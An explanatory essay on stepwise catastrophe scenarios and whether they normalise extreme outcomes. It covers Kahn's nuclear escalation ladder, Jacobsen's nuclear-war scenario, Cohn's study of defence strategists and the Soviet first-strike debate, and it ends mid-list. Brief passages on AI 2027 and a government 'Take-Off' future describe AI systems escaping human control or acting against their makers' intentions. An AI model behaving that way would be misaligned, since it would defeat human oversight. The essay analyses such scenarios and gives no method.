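# Step-by-step catastrophe scenarios: how they shape public understanding, and whether they normalise extreme outcomes

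## What a scenario is and what "normalise" can mean

A catastrophe scenario is an account of how a disaster could come about, usually as a chain of events that begins in the present. Military strategists have written such accounts since the early Cold War, when nuclear planners had almost no real cases to learn from. Oil companies, climate scientists, governments and journalists later took up the form, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to describe how advanced AI systems might escape human control. People who write these scenarios generally hope that readers who can picture a disaster will help prevent it. Critics fear that people who read many of them may come to see catastrophe as ordinary or inevitable.

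Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which of several effects they mean by "normalise". It also depends on what sort of text the public has been reading.

### Scenarios, forecasts, wargames and fiction

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant a plot outline with instructions for the people backstage. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace its move into strategy to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. By one account, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the label for Kahn's hypothetical stories, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland also analysed 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning. Most describe a scenario as a plausible narrative about the future that depends on events outside the planner's control.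 Many add that scenarios come in sets whose members differ in meaningful ways.

A narrower definition is more useful for studying catastrophe stories. In this sense, a scenario is a described sequence of hypothetical events leading from the present to some outcome, and it need not include a probability. This is close to Kahn's usage. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which sets out his account, describes a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly produce the situation the analyst has in mind. Climate scientists use the word a little differently. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a scenario describes a possible future state of the world, so it may include little about the events leading there.

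A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that can be scored later. The IPCC (2007) distinguishes forecasts, which indicate the outcomes their makers consider most likely, from scenarios, which are alternative images with no likelihood attached. When critics complained that scenarios were divorced from reality and therefore dangerous, Kahn replied that analysts do not use them to predict, and that many real sequences of events look plausible only because they happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for a contingency if it is plausible and consequential, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds.

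Large-scale nuclear war has appeared in all of these forms. Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* follows a North Korean attack on the United States minute by minute to the end of civilisation (reviewed for the Arms Control Association in Collina (2024), *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes*). The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Harvard seminar, covers a forecast of the same danger, with a date and a threshold but no sequence of events. The forecast comes from a survey that asked experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, how likely it was that a nuclear event would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent, and the median superforecaster answered 1 percent.

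The ending of a wargame is not decided in advance. The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a model of warfare that starts from a scenario and in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. The scenario is only one part of the game, along with rules, players and umpires. In Proud Prophet, a classified series of games that President Ronald Reagan ordered in 1983, civilian and military planners spent two weeks playing through ways a nuclear war might begin.

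Fiction is harder to separate from scenarios. In the same year the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Its makers did not have to defend each event as something that could happen, as scenario writers do, although Spaniol and Rowland concede that every scenario is necessarily fiction. Scenarios differ from other fiction in what the writer claims for the story and what the reader is supposed to do with it. Jacobsen's invented president is a character in a drama, but also part of an argument about how the American launch system works.

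In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) combine a scenario with a forecast. They tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable AI systems. They call the text a "scenario forecast" and say they aim for predictive accuracy. The plot drew on around 25 tabletop exercises, which are closely related to wargames. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The plot is thus a scenario and the date is a forecast, since in the IPCC's usage a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". A reader who takes the title as the median estimate misreads that forecast. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* also records a proposal to coin a word for something between "scenario"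 and "forecast", for cases where analysts can put probabilities on the range of futures.

### What makes a scenario stepwise

In a stepwise escalation scenario, each step raises the stakes and makes the next step possible, until the sequence ends in an extreme outcome. The classic template is Kahn's escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe moves in a conflict. Jacobsen's plot is a clear example. As Collina retells it, the whole war lasts 72 minutes. North Korea launches a missile, and officials tell the US president three minutes and 15 seconds later. At nine minutes, an attempt to intercept the missile fails. At 23 minutes, after a detonation in California, the president orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads. The American missiles have to fly over Russia, which mistakes them for an attack on itself and responds with 1,000 warheads. The United States then fires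 everything it has left.

The minute marks give the order of events, but the causal links matter more. Russia fires *because* of the flight path, and a different path would stop or change the story. The stakes rise from a single launch to 82 warheads, then to 1,000, then to whole arsenals. Spaniol and Rowland cite the planner Kees van der Heijden's remark that scenarios come from causal rather than probabilistic thinking. A scenario writer asks what could cause the next event, and a reader may find every link convincing without asking how often it would hold.

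The last ingredient is the branch point, a moment when a different choice would change what follows. Kahn wanted analysts to locate these points and explore the branches more or less systematically. Jacobsen follows one path, but Collina notes that aides could have moved the president to a remote place to wait for better information, or the United States could have fired from submarines, whose missiles need not cross Russia. *AI 2027* includes a branch in its text. The story was written period by period to one ending (the "race"), and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending was then written from roughly the same premises. It seems reasonable to suspect that visible branches make an outcome look less inevitable, but experiments would have to test that hypothesis.

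A detailed chain of events can also leave out a step. In *Politically unthinkable*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use keeps occurring in scenarios when no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Michaels points to the political difficulty of using one, which scenario writers tend to leave out.

Many official scenarios are not stepwise in this sense. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) started from six uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, and combined them into five contrasting futures. For the original 2023 set, the office defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its analysts narrowed these to 13 coherent ones, and experts chose the final five by vote. In one of the updated futures, "Take-Off", AI systems that do not act as people intend pose severe risks. The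 office declines to estimate how likely any of the five futures is.

Whether a scenario appears alone or in a set may matter to readers as much as its content. A civil servant reading *AI Scenarios 2030* sees the worst future alongside four others, while Jacobsen's reader sees only the worst one. But a set can also leave out possibilities. *Polyscene* (2026), a work on automating scenario planning, notes that a typical workshop produces only three to five narratives and that participants drift towards the futures that feel most familiar.

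### Five meanings of "normalise"

People who accuse scenarios of normalising catastrophe rarely say which change they mean. A 2019 opinion piece on the website Common Dreams asked whether nuclear war games run the long-term danger of "normalizing these weapons". That could mean that people get used to hearing about the weapons, stop fearing them, or come to approve of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes a more specific fear. Critics of the Reagan administration, which was planning for a long nuclear war, thought that anything that made nuclear war seem less than doomsday made it more likely that somebody would try it. They worried about approval and about the actual chance of war, which can change even if the public's estimate of it does not.

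"Normalisation" is best treated as an umbrella word for five separate changes, each with its own test.

| Sense | What a researcher would measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: knowing of an outcome and of the steps that could lead to it | Recall and recognition of the outcome and the steps | Readers know no more than non-readers |
| Judged likelihood: the probability a person gives the outcome, up to the belief that it is inevitable | A numerical estimate for a defined event by a fixed date; belief that people could still prevent it | Estimates stay level or fall |
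| Habituation: a weaker emotional response after repeated exposure | Fear ratings, heart rate or skin response at each exposure | The response holds steady or grows |
| Acceptance: judging an outcome, or an act that leads to it, as less wrong or more tolerable than before | Ratings of wrongness; support for the act | Ratings stay level or become harsher |
| Legitimacy: the standing of an outcome as a respectable subject for public and official discussion | How often, and in what tone, officials, legislators and major newspapers discuss it | No change, or a rise that began before the scenario appeared |

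Familiarity is the change that scenario writers openly want. In *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’* (Mechanic, 2024), Jacobsen says that things can change only if people know about the danger. A rise in familiarity is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. The worry must be that it also brings one of the other changes.

Measuring judged likelihood requires a carefully worded question. "Will there be a nuclear war?" doesn't specify a date or the size of the war, so two people who believe the same thing may give different numbers. Jacobsen also told Mechanic that a nuclear war, once it starts, almost certainly will not stop. A reader who accepts this will think total war more likely *if* somebody launches a first missile, but may not think a first launch any more likely than before. A careful survey would ask separately how likely a first launch is and how likely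 it is to lead to total war.

Habituation means that a response fades over several exposures, so a single reading can't show it. Boredom with a text can also cause the response to fade. If readers react weakly to a text on the fourth reading but strongly to a new account of the same disaster, they are tired of the text but not yet numb to the disaster.

Acceptance of an outcome differs from acceptance of the acts that lead to it. Hardly anyone will rate the death of billions as tolerable, whatever they have read. Opinion could shift more on acts that might lead there, such as a "limited" nuclear strike or the release of an AI system that its makers do not fully control. A study that measures only attitudes to the final outcome could easily miss that shift.

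Unlike the rest, legitimacy belongs more to institutions and public debate than to individual minds. Treating an outcome as a respectable subject for discussion does not mean finding it acceptable. A parliament may hold hearings on human extinction because its members find the prospect intolerable.

A person can come to see an outcome as more likely but less acceptable. A reader might open Jacobsen's book believing that nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next 20 years and that a small nuclear strike might be a defensible way to end a conventional war, then finish it believing that the chance is 5 percent and that no nuclear strike could ever be defensible. A researcher who asked only about the probability would report normalisation, while one who asked only about the strike would report the reverse. Jacobsen wanted roughly this combination, since Collina quotes her wish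 to show "just how horrifying a nuclear war would be". A war planner could hold the opposite views, thinking nuclear war improbable but survivable.

### The comparison that a causal claim needs

If people who have read a stepwise scenario rate the disaster as more probable than people who have not, the steps may be the cause, but any mention of the disaster might have had the same effect by making people think about it. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs one group that reads about the outcome as a chain of steps, another that reads about the same outcome without the steps, and a control group that reads nothing about it.

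Call the average answers in these groups S (steps), O (outcome only) and N (nothing). Then

S − N = (S − O) + (O − N).

The left side is the scenario's total effect. On the right, S − O is the effect of the steps, and O − N is the effect of raising the subject at all. If S, O and N were, for example, 10, 9 and 4 percent, the scenario would raise judged likelihood by six percentage points, one from the steps and five from raising the subject. In a study that compared only S with N, all six would seem to come from the steps.

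The texts must match in other respects, which is difficult in practice. A chain of steps adds length and detail, so the outcome-only text must be equally long and vivid, with an equally severe ending, perhaps through a fuller description of the aftermath. Otherwise S − O mixes the effect of the steps with the effect of longer or better prose. The comparison works for familiarity, judged likelihood and acceptance, and for habituation if the groups return for several sessions. It hardly works for legitimacy, because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to read different texts.

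### What different kinds of study can show

An experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups differ, on average, only in what they read. No other design supports a causal claim as directly, but the setting is artificial. Participants typically read a short text for pay and answer questions minutes later, which is very different from finishing a frightening book by choice and talking about it for a month.

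Before-and-after surveys question the same people on either side of a real event, such as a broadcast. They study a real audience's response to a real work, but other news arrives in the meantime, and the people who choose to watch may have differed from everyone else to begin with. A comparison group of non-viewers helps account for the other news, but does less to account for those initial differences.

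A poll records what a population believes at one moment, and a series of polls can show a trend, but neither identifies the cause. Differences in wording can also outweigh the differences in belief that a pollster wants to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers in which the median predicted date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Polls about AI catastrophe have the same problem, so a change between two polls means little unless the questions match.

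Documents (memoranda, speeches, diaries, official reports) show what particular people wrote, when they wrote it, and sometimes what they had read beforehand. They are the natural evidence for legitimacy, and often the only evidence about officials who worked in secret. *AI Scenarios 2030* would be part of this evidence, because it shows a government office treating severe risk from AI as a proper subject for planning. It cannot show by itself that earlier scenarios caused this, since the office might have taken up the subject because of the technology itself. A historian can strengthen the case by finding an official who names a scenario as the reason for a decision, though officials can be mistaken about their own reasons.

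## Escalation ladders in nuclear strategy

Kahn came to think that leaders could climb towards nuclear war one step at a time, but in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he treated escalation as something they would probably fail to control. According to a 2023 article in Prospect, a British magazine, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation in stages, at least early on. The crisis is unlikely to fully explain his change of view, because he published a first ladder, with 16 steps, in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* the same year.

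Duck of Minerva's *The ladder of escalation* (2006) describes the ladder as part of Kahn's critique of "massive retaliation", the Eisenhower administration's policy of threatening a nuclear response even to a conventional Soviet attack. Under that policy, a president who faced a small provocation could either do very little or risk nuclear war. Kahn wanted to set out the options in between.

### The 44 rungs

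By the time of *On Escalation* (1965), the ladder had 44 rungs in seven groups separated by thresholds. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces Kahn's descriptions of the rungs.

| Group | Rungs | What changes on entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Governments begin to use the language of crisis |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Somebody "rocks the boat" and starts a crisis that could get out of hand |
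| Intense crises | 10–20 | Many people come to believe that nuclear war could really happen |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | One side openly and deliberately uses nuclear weapons |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks reach a superpower's homeland |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | All-out war begins, but commanders try to limit civilian deaths |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Cities become targets |

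The ladder starts with an Ostensible Crisis (rung 1), in which one or both governments announce, not quite believably, that they will escalate unless the dispute ends soon. By a Dramatic Military Confrontation (rung 9), the two sides are in a direct test of nerve. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote in July 1965 that the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened everybody, seemed to have reached only rung 9.

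Rung 10 of Kahn's escalation ladder is a provocative break in diplomatic relations. It does less physical harm than some lower rungs, but Kahn placed it above them because he thought it would end "nuclear incredulity", the feeling that the weapons exist but nobody will really use them. One threshold on the ladder is therefore a rise in how likely people think nuclear use is.

In a Barely Nuclear War (rung 15), a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or one side uses one and pretends it was an accident. Kahn kept this below the main nuclear threshold because the other side might accept it as an isolated episode. Rung 21 is the first unmistakably deliberate use of nuclear weapons since 1945, and he expected the attacker to use them more to warn, punish or bargain than to destroy the enemy's forces. At rung 26, one side hits an empty desert or a remote mountain top inside the enemy's homeland.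 The attack may kill nobody, but both sides can see that it crosses a line. By rung 39, the two sides are destroying each other's cities in turn, which Kahn called "city trading". At rung 44, Spasm or Insensate War, commanders fire everything and make no further decisions.

The historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons above rung 15. About twenty is a fairer figure, because several of those rungs are evacuations, declarations, an ultimatum or an embargo. Even twenty is a remarkable number of distinctions to draw within a kind of war that nobody has fought.

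### Generating scenarios and finding places to stop

Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator". A writer picks a quarrel for the bottom and an aftermath for the top, then asks at each rung who moves, why, and what the other side could do instead. If the writer can skip rungs but not go back down, there are 2⁴² routes from rung 1 to rung 44, or about 4.4 trillion. Most would make no sense as stories, but Kahn built the ladder to produce and compare many paths.

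*A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (1963), a report by Kahn and colleagues at his institute for the US Defense Department, describes starting from an interesting end point and looking for the "least implausible" route to it. Their example is a large conventional war between the United States and Brazil, which were friendly at the time. They gave Brazil a decade of stability and fast growth, then an aggressive government, then a war or revolution in which the Americans intervened. If the route still looked weak, the analyst could change the ending too. The method is sensible for studying a contingency, but finding a route this way is poor evidence that it is likely. Readers follow the events from beginning to end and may not realise that the author chose the ending first.

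Kahn insisted that the ladder was a metaphor and offered a second one, an elevator in a seven-floor department store where each floor has options of varying intensity. The elevator metaphor emphasises the thresholds and the choices available at each level. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reprints a passage in which Kahn wrote that many fairly continuous paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war, and that nobody has to follow any of them to the end.

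The two sides bargain by taking risks. Either could usually win a limited conflict by trying harder, if the other did not match the effort. According to Kahn, each side holds back mainly because it fears that the other will react, or overreact, and much less because of the drawbacks of the next step itself. A side with a marked advantage over a stretch of the ladder has what he called "escalation dominance" there, and its opponent has to decide whether to climb further or settle.

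A stopping point has to be a line that both sides can recognise in the middle of a war. Kahn thought the clearest such line was between using and not using nuclear weapons. But he thought two or three uses would weaken it, and he expected uncontrolled escalation to be more likely after a second or third use than after the first. De-escalation is harder than escalation because it usually needs both sides to agree, while one side can start a quarrel alone.

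Kahn had some evidence that scenarios improved professional thinking. In more or less formal polls by Kahn and others, most American analysts said that a nuclear war would most likely begin inadvertently in a very tense crisis. Yet the 1963 report estimates that in the 1950s about 90 percent of professional attention went to a calculated Soviet attack in normal times, and the rest to accidental war in normal times. The report gives scenarios and war games part of the credit for the later shift towards crises. Kahn made his living from scenarios, so he was not a neutral witness. The mechanism is believable, though, because anyone who has to write down how a war starts will notice that "out of the blue" explains little.

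### Kahn's defence of thinking about nuclear war

Much of the criticism of *On Thermonuclear War* was about whether anyone should have written such a book. Kahn responded with *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), the opening of *Thinking About the Unthinkable*.

Kahn argues that thermonuclear war may be immoral, insane or unlikely, but it is not impossible. He points out that his readers already run the risk, because the weapons exist and most people reject both far-reaching unilateral disarmament and preventive war. A country that keeps such weapons therefore has to ask how an accident might happen and what would follow.

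The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that thinking about the danger can reduce it. Kahn acknowledged that thinking about something bad does not always help. Everybody dies, he noted, and it is a good thing that few people dwell on it. He accepted that it is often better not to think about something bad if thought will not improve it, and that people may even avoid some evils by keeping quiet about them. But he thought nuclear war was more like an illness that kills people who are too ashamed or frightened to learn the symptoms. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Kahn's book in *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961), described a similar reluctance to think straight, which grows with the horror of the subject. He added that it also tempts people into wishful or fearful thinking.

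These premises support only the study of nuclear war. To support publishing the results, Kahn added that laypeople in a democracy must decide when experts disagree, and that outsiders may have ideas that officials lack. He was less confident about this part of the argument, writing that some objections to public discussion might be sound, though he thought they were wrong.

Kahn also defended his detached tone. He argued that nobody reminds a surgeon of the patient's children during an operation, and that strategists deserve the same tolerance. The comparison is limited because a surgeon has thousands of earlier operations to learn from and finds out whether the patient lives. Surgeons also don't usually operate in front of a lay audience, so their detachment has little chance to change what the public finds tolerable.

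Kahn disliked fatalism as much as denial. He warned that people who assume the worst is inevitable become defeatist, prepare badly, and feel pressure to strike first or concede too much. He would have considered a scenario a failure if it convinced readers that nuclear war was bound to happen.

### Making nuclear use thinkable

In a 1961 review, James Newman, a mathematician and *Scientific American* editor, called Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963), another commentator, Ralph Lapp, read the same book and classed Kahn with the supporters of disarmament. Kahn's general reply to such attacks was that readers had transferred their horror of nuclear war to the person reporting on it, like kings who punished messengers for bad news.

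Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who had worked on game theory, made the moral objection more carefully in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). A *Book Review* from the time opens with the question of whether people who see nuclear war as the greatest of human tragedies can begin a dialogue with the "strategists". Kahn had partly conceded the difficulty, writing that the ideal analyst would have "disciplined empathy" but that the mind recoils from probing these problems deeply while remaining conscious of the human tragedy at every moment. Carol Cohn later studied defence intellectuals' detachment from that tragedy at first hand.

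The reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that most people rely on nuclear war being unthinkable to keep it improbable. In the reviewer's view, Kahn's graded steps take away the mystery and make nuclear war seem ordinary, and people rarely resist what seems banal. The reviewer thought this had perhaps already happened, and asked who would be shocked if the president used "little" atomic bombs in Vietnam the next day.

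The review's ending counts against that suggestion. It reports that when Kahn was asked why the United States did not use its full power in Vietnam, he answered "public opinion". American forces then fought on until 1973 without using nuclear weapons. Acceptance of nuclear use could still have risen without reaching the level a president would need, but nobody in this exchange had measured it.

The case for a change in legitimacy is stronger. New Left Review's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a hostile review, concedes that Kahn's thesis about controlled nuclear war had become orthodoxy among Western strategists. Kahn also had few rivals in public writing on limited uses of strategic nuclear weapons. In 1967, the review article *When the Fighting Has to Stop* listed only a couple of his chapters and one other book focused on the subject. According to Duck of Minerva, the idea of a "winnable" nuclear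 war became influential in its own right in the 1970s and 1980s, when American officials argued over a scenario of a Soviet first strike. Kahn's ladder may have contributed to this, but so may new missiles and worsening relations with Moscow.

Kahn's main answer to the charge, which the New York reviewer thought "not such a bad one", was that nations would escalate anyway and had better know the risks. He was also shocked that some people saw humanitarian value in believing that any nuclear war must be total, on the theory that this belief keeps war unthinkable. He argued that a government that had never considered any alternative might destroy cities simply because it had not thought about what it was doing.

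Kahn recalled that around 1960 most audiences at his lectures would have expected the president to answer a Soviet strike on New York with a massive attack. By 1965 the overwhelming majority wanted the president to get on the hotline to Moscow, and Kahn attributed the change to both serious and fictional discussions of such crises. But the hotline dates from 1963, so nobody could have suggested using it in 1960, and the Cuban missile crisis had happened in between. His recollection fits the view that scenarios make nuclear war seem more controllable, though we can't tell from it how much of the change came from scenarios and how much from the news.

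Kahn's text contains a clearer case of normalisation. At rung 11, "super-ready status", he remarks that keeping strategic forces on ready triggers would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier but now drew hardly any in the United States. He says the practice had come about "by accumulation". If he was right, Americans got used to the alert by living with it and didn't need a scenario to make it seem normal.

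### Rational control

Rand Rosenblatt, who reviewed Kahn's *On Escalation* for the *Harvard Crimson* in November 1965, thought that readers who called Kahn cold-blooded had not taken their criticism far enough. In *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, Rosenblatt accepts that Kahn wanted to avoid nuclear war but objects to his thin idea of rationality, in which force is rational if it stays under reasonable control and serves its user's goals, whatever those goals are. Rosenblatt also objects that Kahn's models leave out who is fighting whom, and why.

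Rosenblatt's test case was Vietnam. The United States had carefully defined its thresholds, such as not bombing North Vietnamese population centres, and had raised the violence by small degrees to force negotiations. Press reports at the time suggested that this had the opposite effect. The case is good evidence that an opponent may not read graded force as a bargaining offer, but weaker evidence against Kahn, who had designed the ladder for two nuclear superpowers. Rosenblatt says only that Washington was playing Kahn's game "consciously or unconsciously", which leaves open whether any official had used the ladder.

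A general complaint is that leaders in a nuclear crisis will be irrational. Kahn replied that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an asylum, and would take the inmates' irrationality into account. The analogy is flawed because the engineer works from outside the asylum and controls the building, while a strategist's plans go to the same leaders whose judgement is in doubt.

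Kahn devoted a chapter of *On Escalation* to the defects of the ladder metaphor and ranked four objections to its upper rungs. He considered long-term instability the most important and the assumption of rationality the least, with the failure to handle ambiguity and the existence of acceptable alternatives to climbing in between. Even two states that manage each crisis well may eventually go to war if crises keep recurring. If every crisis carried a 2 percent chance of war, for instance, the chance of at least one war in 30 independent crises would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Kahn concluded that even slow, rung-by-rung escalation was a dangerous strategy to rely on.

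In *Herman Kahn* (2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon admires Kahn's mind but argues that American plans and writing on escalation presumed Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, and that evidence from after the Cold War showed this assumption was badly mistaken. Kahn had seen the problem, since he drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one, but this did not solve it, because a stopping point works only if both sides recognise it.

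### Knowing the unknowable

Prospect quotes a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission who thought it absurd for analysts to claim answers to questions that nobody can conclusively answer. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, calls Kahn's statements "oracular" and finds no reason to treat his assumptions as data. Rapoport similarly objected that strategic calculation needs probabilities, and that there is no series of past nuclear wars from which to estimate them. New Left Review's critic agreed with Kahn that civil defence could reduce casualties, joking that a nuclear war on earth would kill hardly anyone if everybody had been evacuated to the moon. The critic's objection was that Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions about how much it would reduce them.

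Kahn agreed with much of this. He wrote that nuclear war was so far from experience that analysts had to rely on abstract reasoning, and that no one really knew how likely things were to go wrong. He defended numbers as the only accurate way to communicate even a hunch, but admitted that they might make it look more certain than it was. He also believed that bad decisions had usually come from too little imagination rather than too much.

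That reply holds for the ladder as a list of possibilities, but not for claims about how people would behave on the upper rungs. Kahn put "exemplary attacks on population" at rung 29 of 44. He conceded that in any crisis of the mid-1960s such an attack would probably belong much higher, and that the lower position assumed a very stable balance of terror. The rung's position thus depends on a guess about how a government would respond to the deliberate killing of its citizens, and the numbered list alone doesn't show that guess.

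### The ladder in the war in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western analysts returned to Kahn's escalation ladder. A writer for Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) matched the conflict to its rungs. Russian troops massed on the border (rungs 5 and 6), violence increased in the Donbas (rung 8), and Russia invaded (rung 12). Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) on the day of the invasion. The writer classed missile attacks on distant civilians as rung 13 and Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory as rung 14, while talk of dirty bombs and nuclear threats pointed towards rungs 15 and 16. The writer concluded that the ladder "remains strong", although some rungs came late or not at all.

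The writer fitted the events to the rungs afterwards and, like Kahn, allowed the war to skip rungs and take them out of order, so it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure to fit. The exercise shows that the ladder is still useful for describing events below the nuclear threshold, but it gives no support to the upper half, which the war had not reached.

Several people who spoke to Prospect in 2023 still valued the ladder. Peter Scoblic, a writer on nuclear policy, found Kahn's approach useful for countering panicky online reactions to the invasion. For those readers, the ordered steps may have made nuclear war seem less imminent by showing how many were left. Freedman called the ladder "too neat" and, without Kahn's explanations, "dangerously misleading". Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, recalled that British officials had mocked it as "99 steps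 to Armageddon". Britain and France never had the forces to fight through such phases.

Other critics want to rebuild the ladder. In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning student essay from 2022, Lo, Ng and Lo point out that "show of force" could cover almost anything and that most states can't use the nuclear rungs at all. American policy in Ukraine does not fit the ladder either, since Washington increased its military aid while promising not to send troops. They also argue that states can create and remove rungs. After a terrorist attack on its parliament in 2001, India developed plans for small, quick strikes into Pakistan, which created a new rung below full-scale war. Pakistan responded with short-range nuclear missiles, which many observers read as an attempt to add a nuclear rung lower down. On this account, a ladder describes one pair of rivals at one time, and either of them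 can change it as they escalate.

*What Kahn Got Wrong* (Tow, 2026) argues that the assumption that both sides read each other's signals in the same way no longer holds. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling, once Kahn's colleague at RAND, had proposed an image without rungs, in which two rivals stand roped together on a curved slope that steepens towards a chasm. Each step down makes a slip more likely, but neither knows by how much.

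## Evidence from experts who worked with extreme scenarios

Strategists and officials worked with nuclear scenarios for years, so if exposure makes catastrophe seem normal, the change should be easiest to find in them. Kahn's critics worried mostly about his ladder's effect on the public, but few members of the public spent long on it. Climate scientists provide a later case, in which many experts came to describe an extreme scenario as the expected future.

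### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) examines how people could spend their working lives calmly discussing nuclear war. In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a workshop run by "defence intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She went to lectures, argued with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

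Cohn liked many of the strategists and didn't find them cold-blooded, but their vocabulary shocked her. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and "collateral damage" meant dead people. Then she learned to speak this way herself and found it fun. The more she talked in this language, she wrote, "the less frightened I was of nuclear war". Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing what had seemed remarkable.

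She thought the abstract words hid the weapons' effects, while mastering the vocabulary gave her a feeling of control. The speaker's position also mattered. A survivor of a nuclear attack describes burned people, but a planner describes damaged communications, so somebody who talks like a planner never has to take the victim's point of view.

Cohn thought the reasoning itself left people out, so more vivid words would not have solved the problem. One of her examples was an analyst's argument about missiles that carry a single warhead each. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side had 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fired all of them would destroy 500 and have none left, while the victim would still have 500. The analyst concluded that the attacker "ends up worse off". The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only missiles and ignores the 1,000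 nuclear explosions in the victim's country.

Cohn tried asking her questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their terms, they talked to her at length, but she found it harder to express her own concerns, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist.

This is good evidence of a fall in fear, though it may not be habituation in the strict sense. Cohn could go for days without thinking about the people who would burn. She once got excited about a new strategic argument against using nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was aghast that she had forgotten the moral arguments. Her horror came back as soon as she thought about the victims, so she seems to have been distracted more than numbed. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute whose 1987 conference produced a working-paper version of the study, similarly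 describes the effect on strategists as delaying a reckoning with the weapons' deadly consequences.

The evidence on acceptance is more mixed. Cohn found herself working within assumptions she had rejected before she arrived, for example that some form of nuclear deterrent was desirable, but she never came to think a nuclear attack was tolerable. She also did not estimate how likely nuclear war was, before or after her time there, and a person can become less frightened of an event without thinking it less likely.

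One observer can show that such a change is possible and suggest how it happens. Cohn's account is more credible because she didn't want to change. She had expected sanitised talk and had prepared to resist it. Other newcomers told her that after a while the language "becomes normal". However, she didn't measure her fear and had no comparison group, and anybody who studies a frightening subject for a year might become calmer. She was also absorbing much more than scenarios, including jargon, jokes, gossip about presidents and the pleasure of being an insider, so we can't tell from her experience whether presenting a scenario step by step has any effect of its own.

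### The Soviet first-strike scenario

Cohn noticed that military analysts planned for whatever the Soviet Union was able to do, because they could not be sure what it intended. She thought they then slid into assuming that it intended to do whatever it could. The scenario of a Soviet first strike, which Michaels traces through decades of American debate, is a good place to look for that shift.

The scenario begins with a Soviet nuclear attack on American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. The Soviet Union spares American cities but threatens to destroy them unless the United States agrees to an immediate ceasefire. The president gives in because retaliation would lead to the cities' destruction, and the Soviet Union gains a decisive political advantage.

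Versions of this story date from the 1950s. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, revived it to argue for Safeguard, a system meant to protect American missiles by shooting down incoming ones. Later advocates, notably the former official Paul Nitze and the physicist Edward Teller, used it in disputes over arms control and the new MX missile. It gained supporters through the 1970s as the Soviet Union put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. One supporter, William Van Cleave, called it "the only prudent scenario" for planning strategic forces. By February 1982 it was in a draft top-secret briefing for President Reagan, which conceded that there was "no way of predicting" how such an attack might come about.

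Critics pointed out that land-based missiles carried less than 20 percent of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, so even a perfect strike on the silos would leave most of those weapons intact. The attack would immediately kill 2 million to 20 million Americans, and no Soviet leader could be confident that a president would not respond. The United States could also launch its missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

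Supporters replied that civil defence would limit Soviet losses. An American government study in 1977 estimated that three days of evacuation could keep Soviet deaths below 20 million, and seven days below 10 million. But the scenario needed both an evacuation and a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union could not have spent a week emptying its cities without losing the surprise.

Michaels accepts most of these objections but thinks they were not enough. Each technical argument invited a technical reply, so the debate stayed on *how* the Soviet Union would attack and hardly touched on *why*. He would have made the scenario's supporters answer four political questions:

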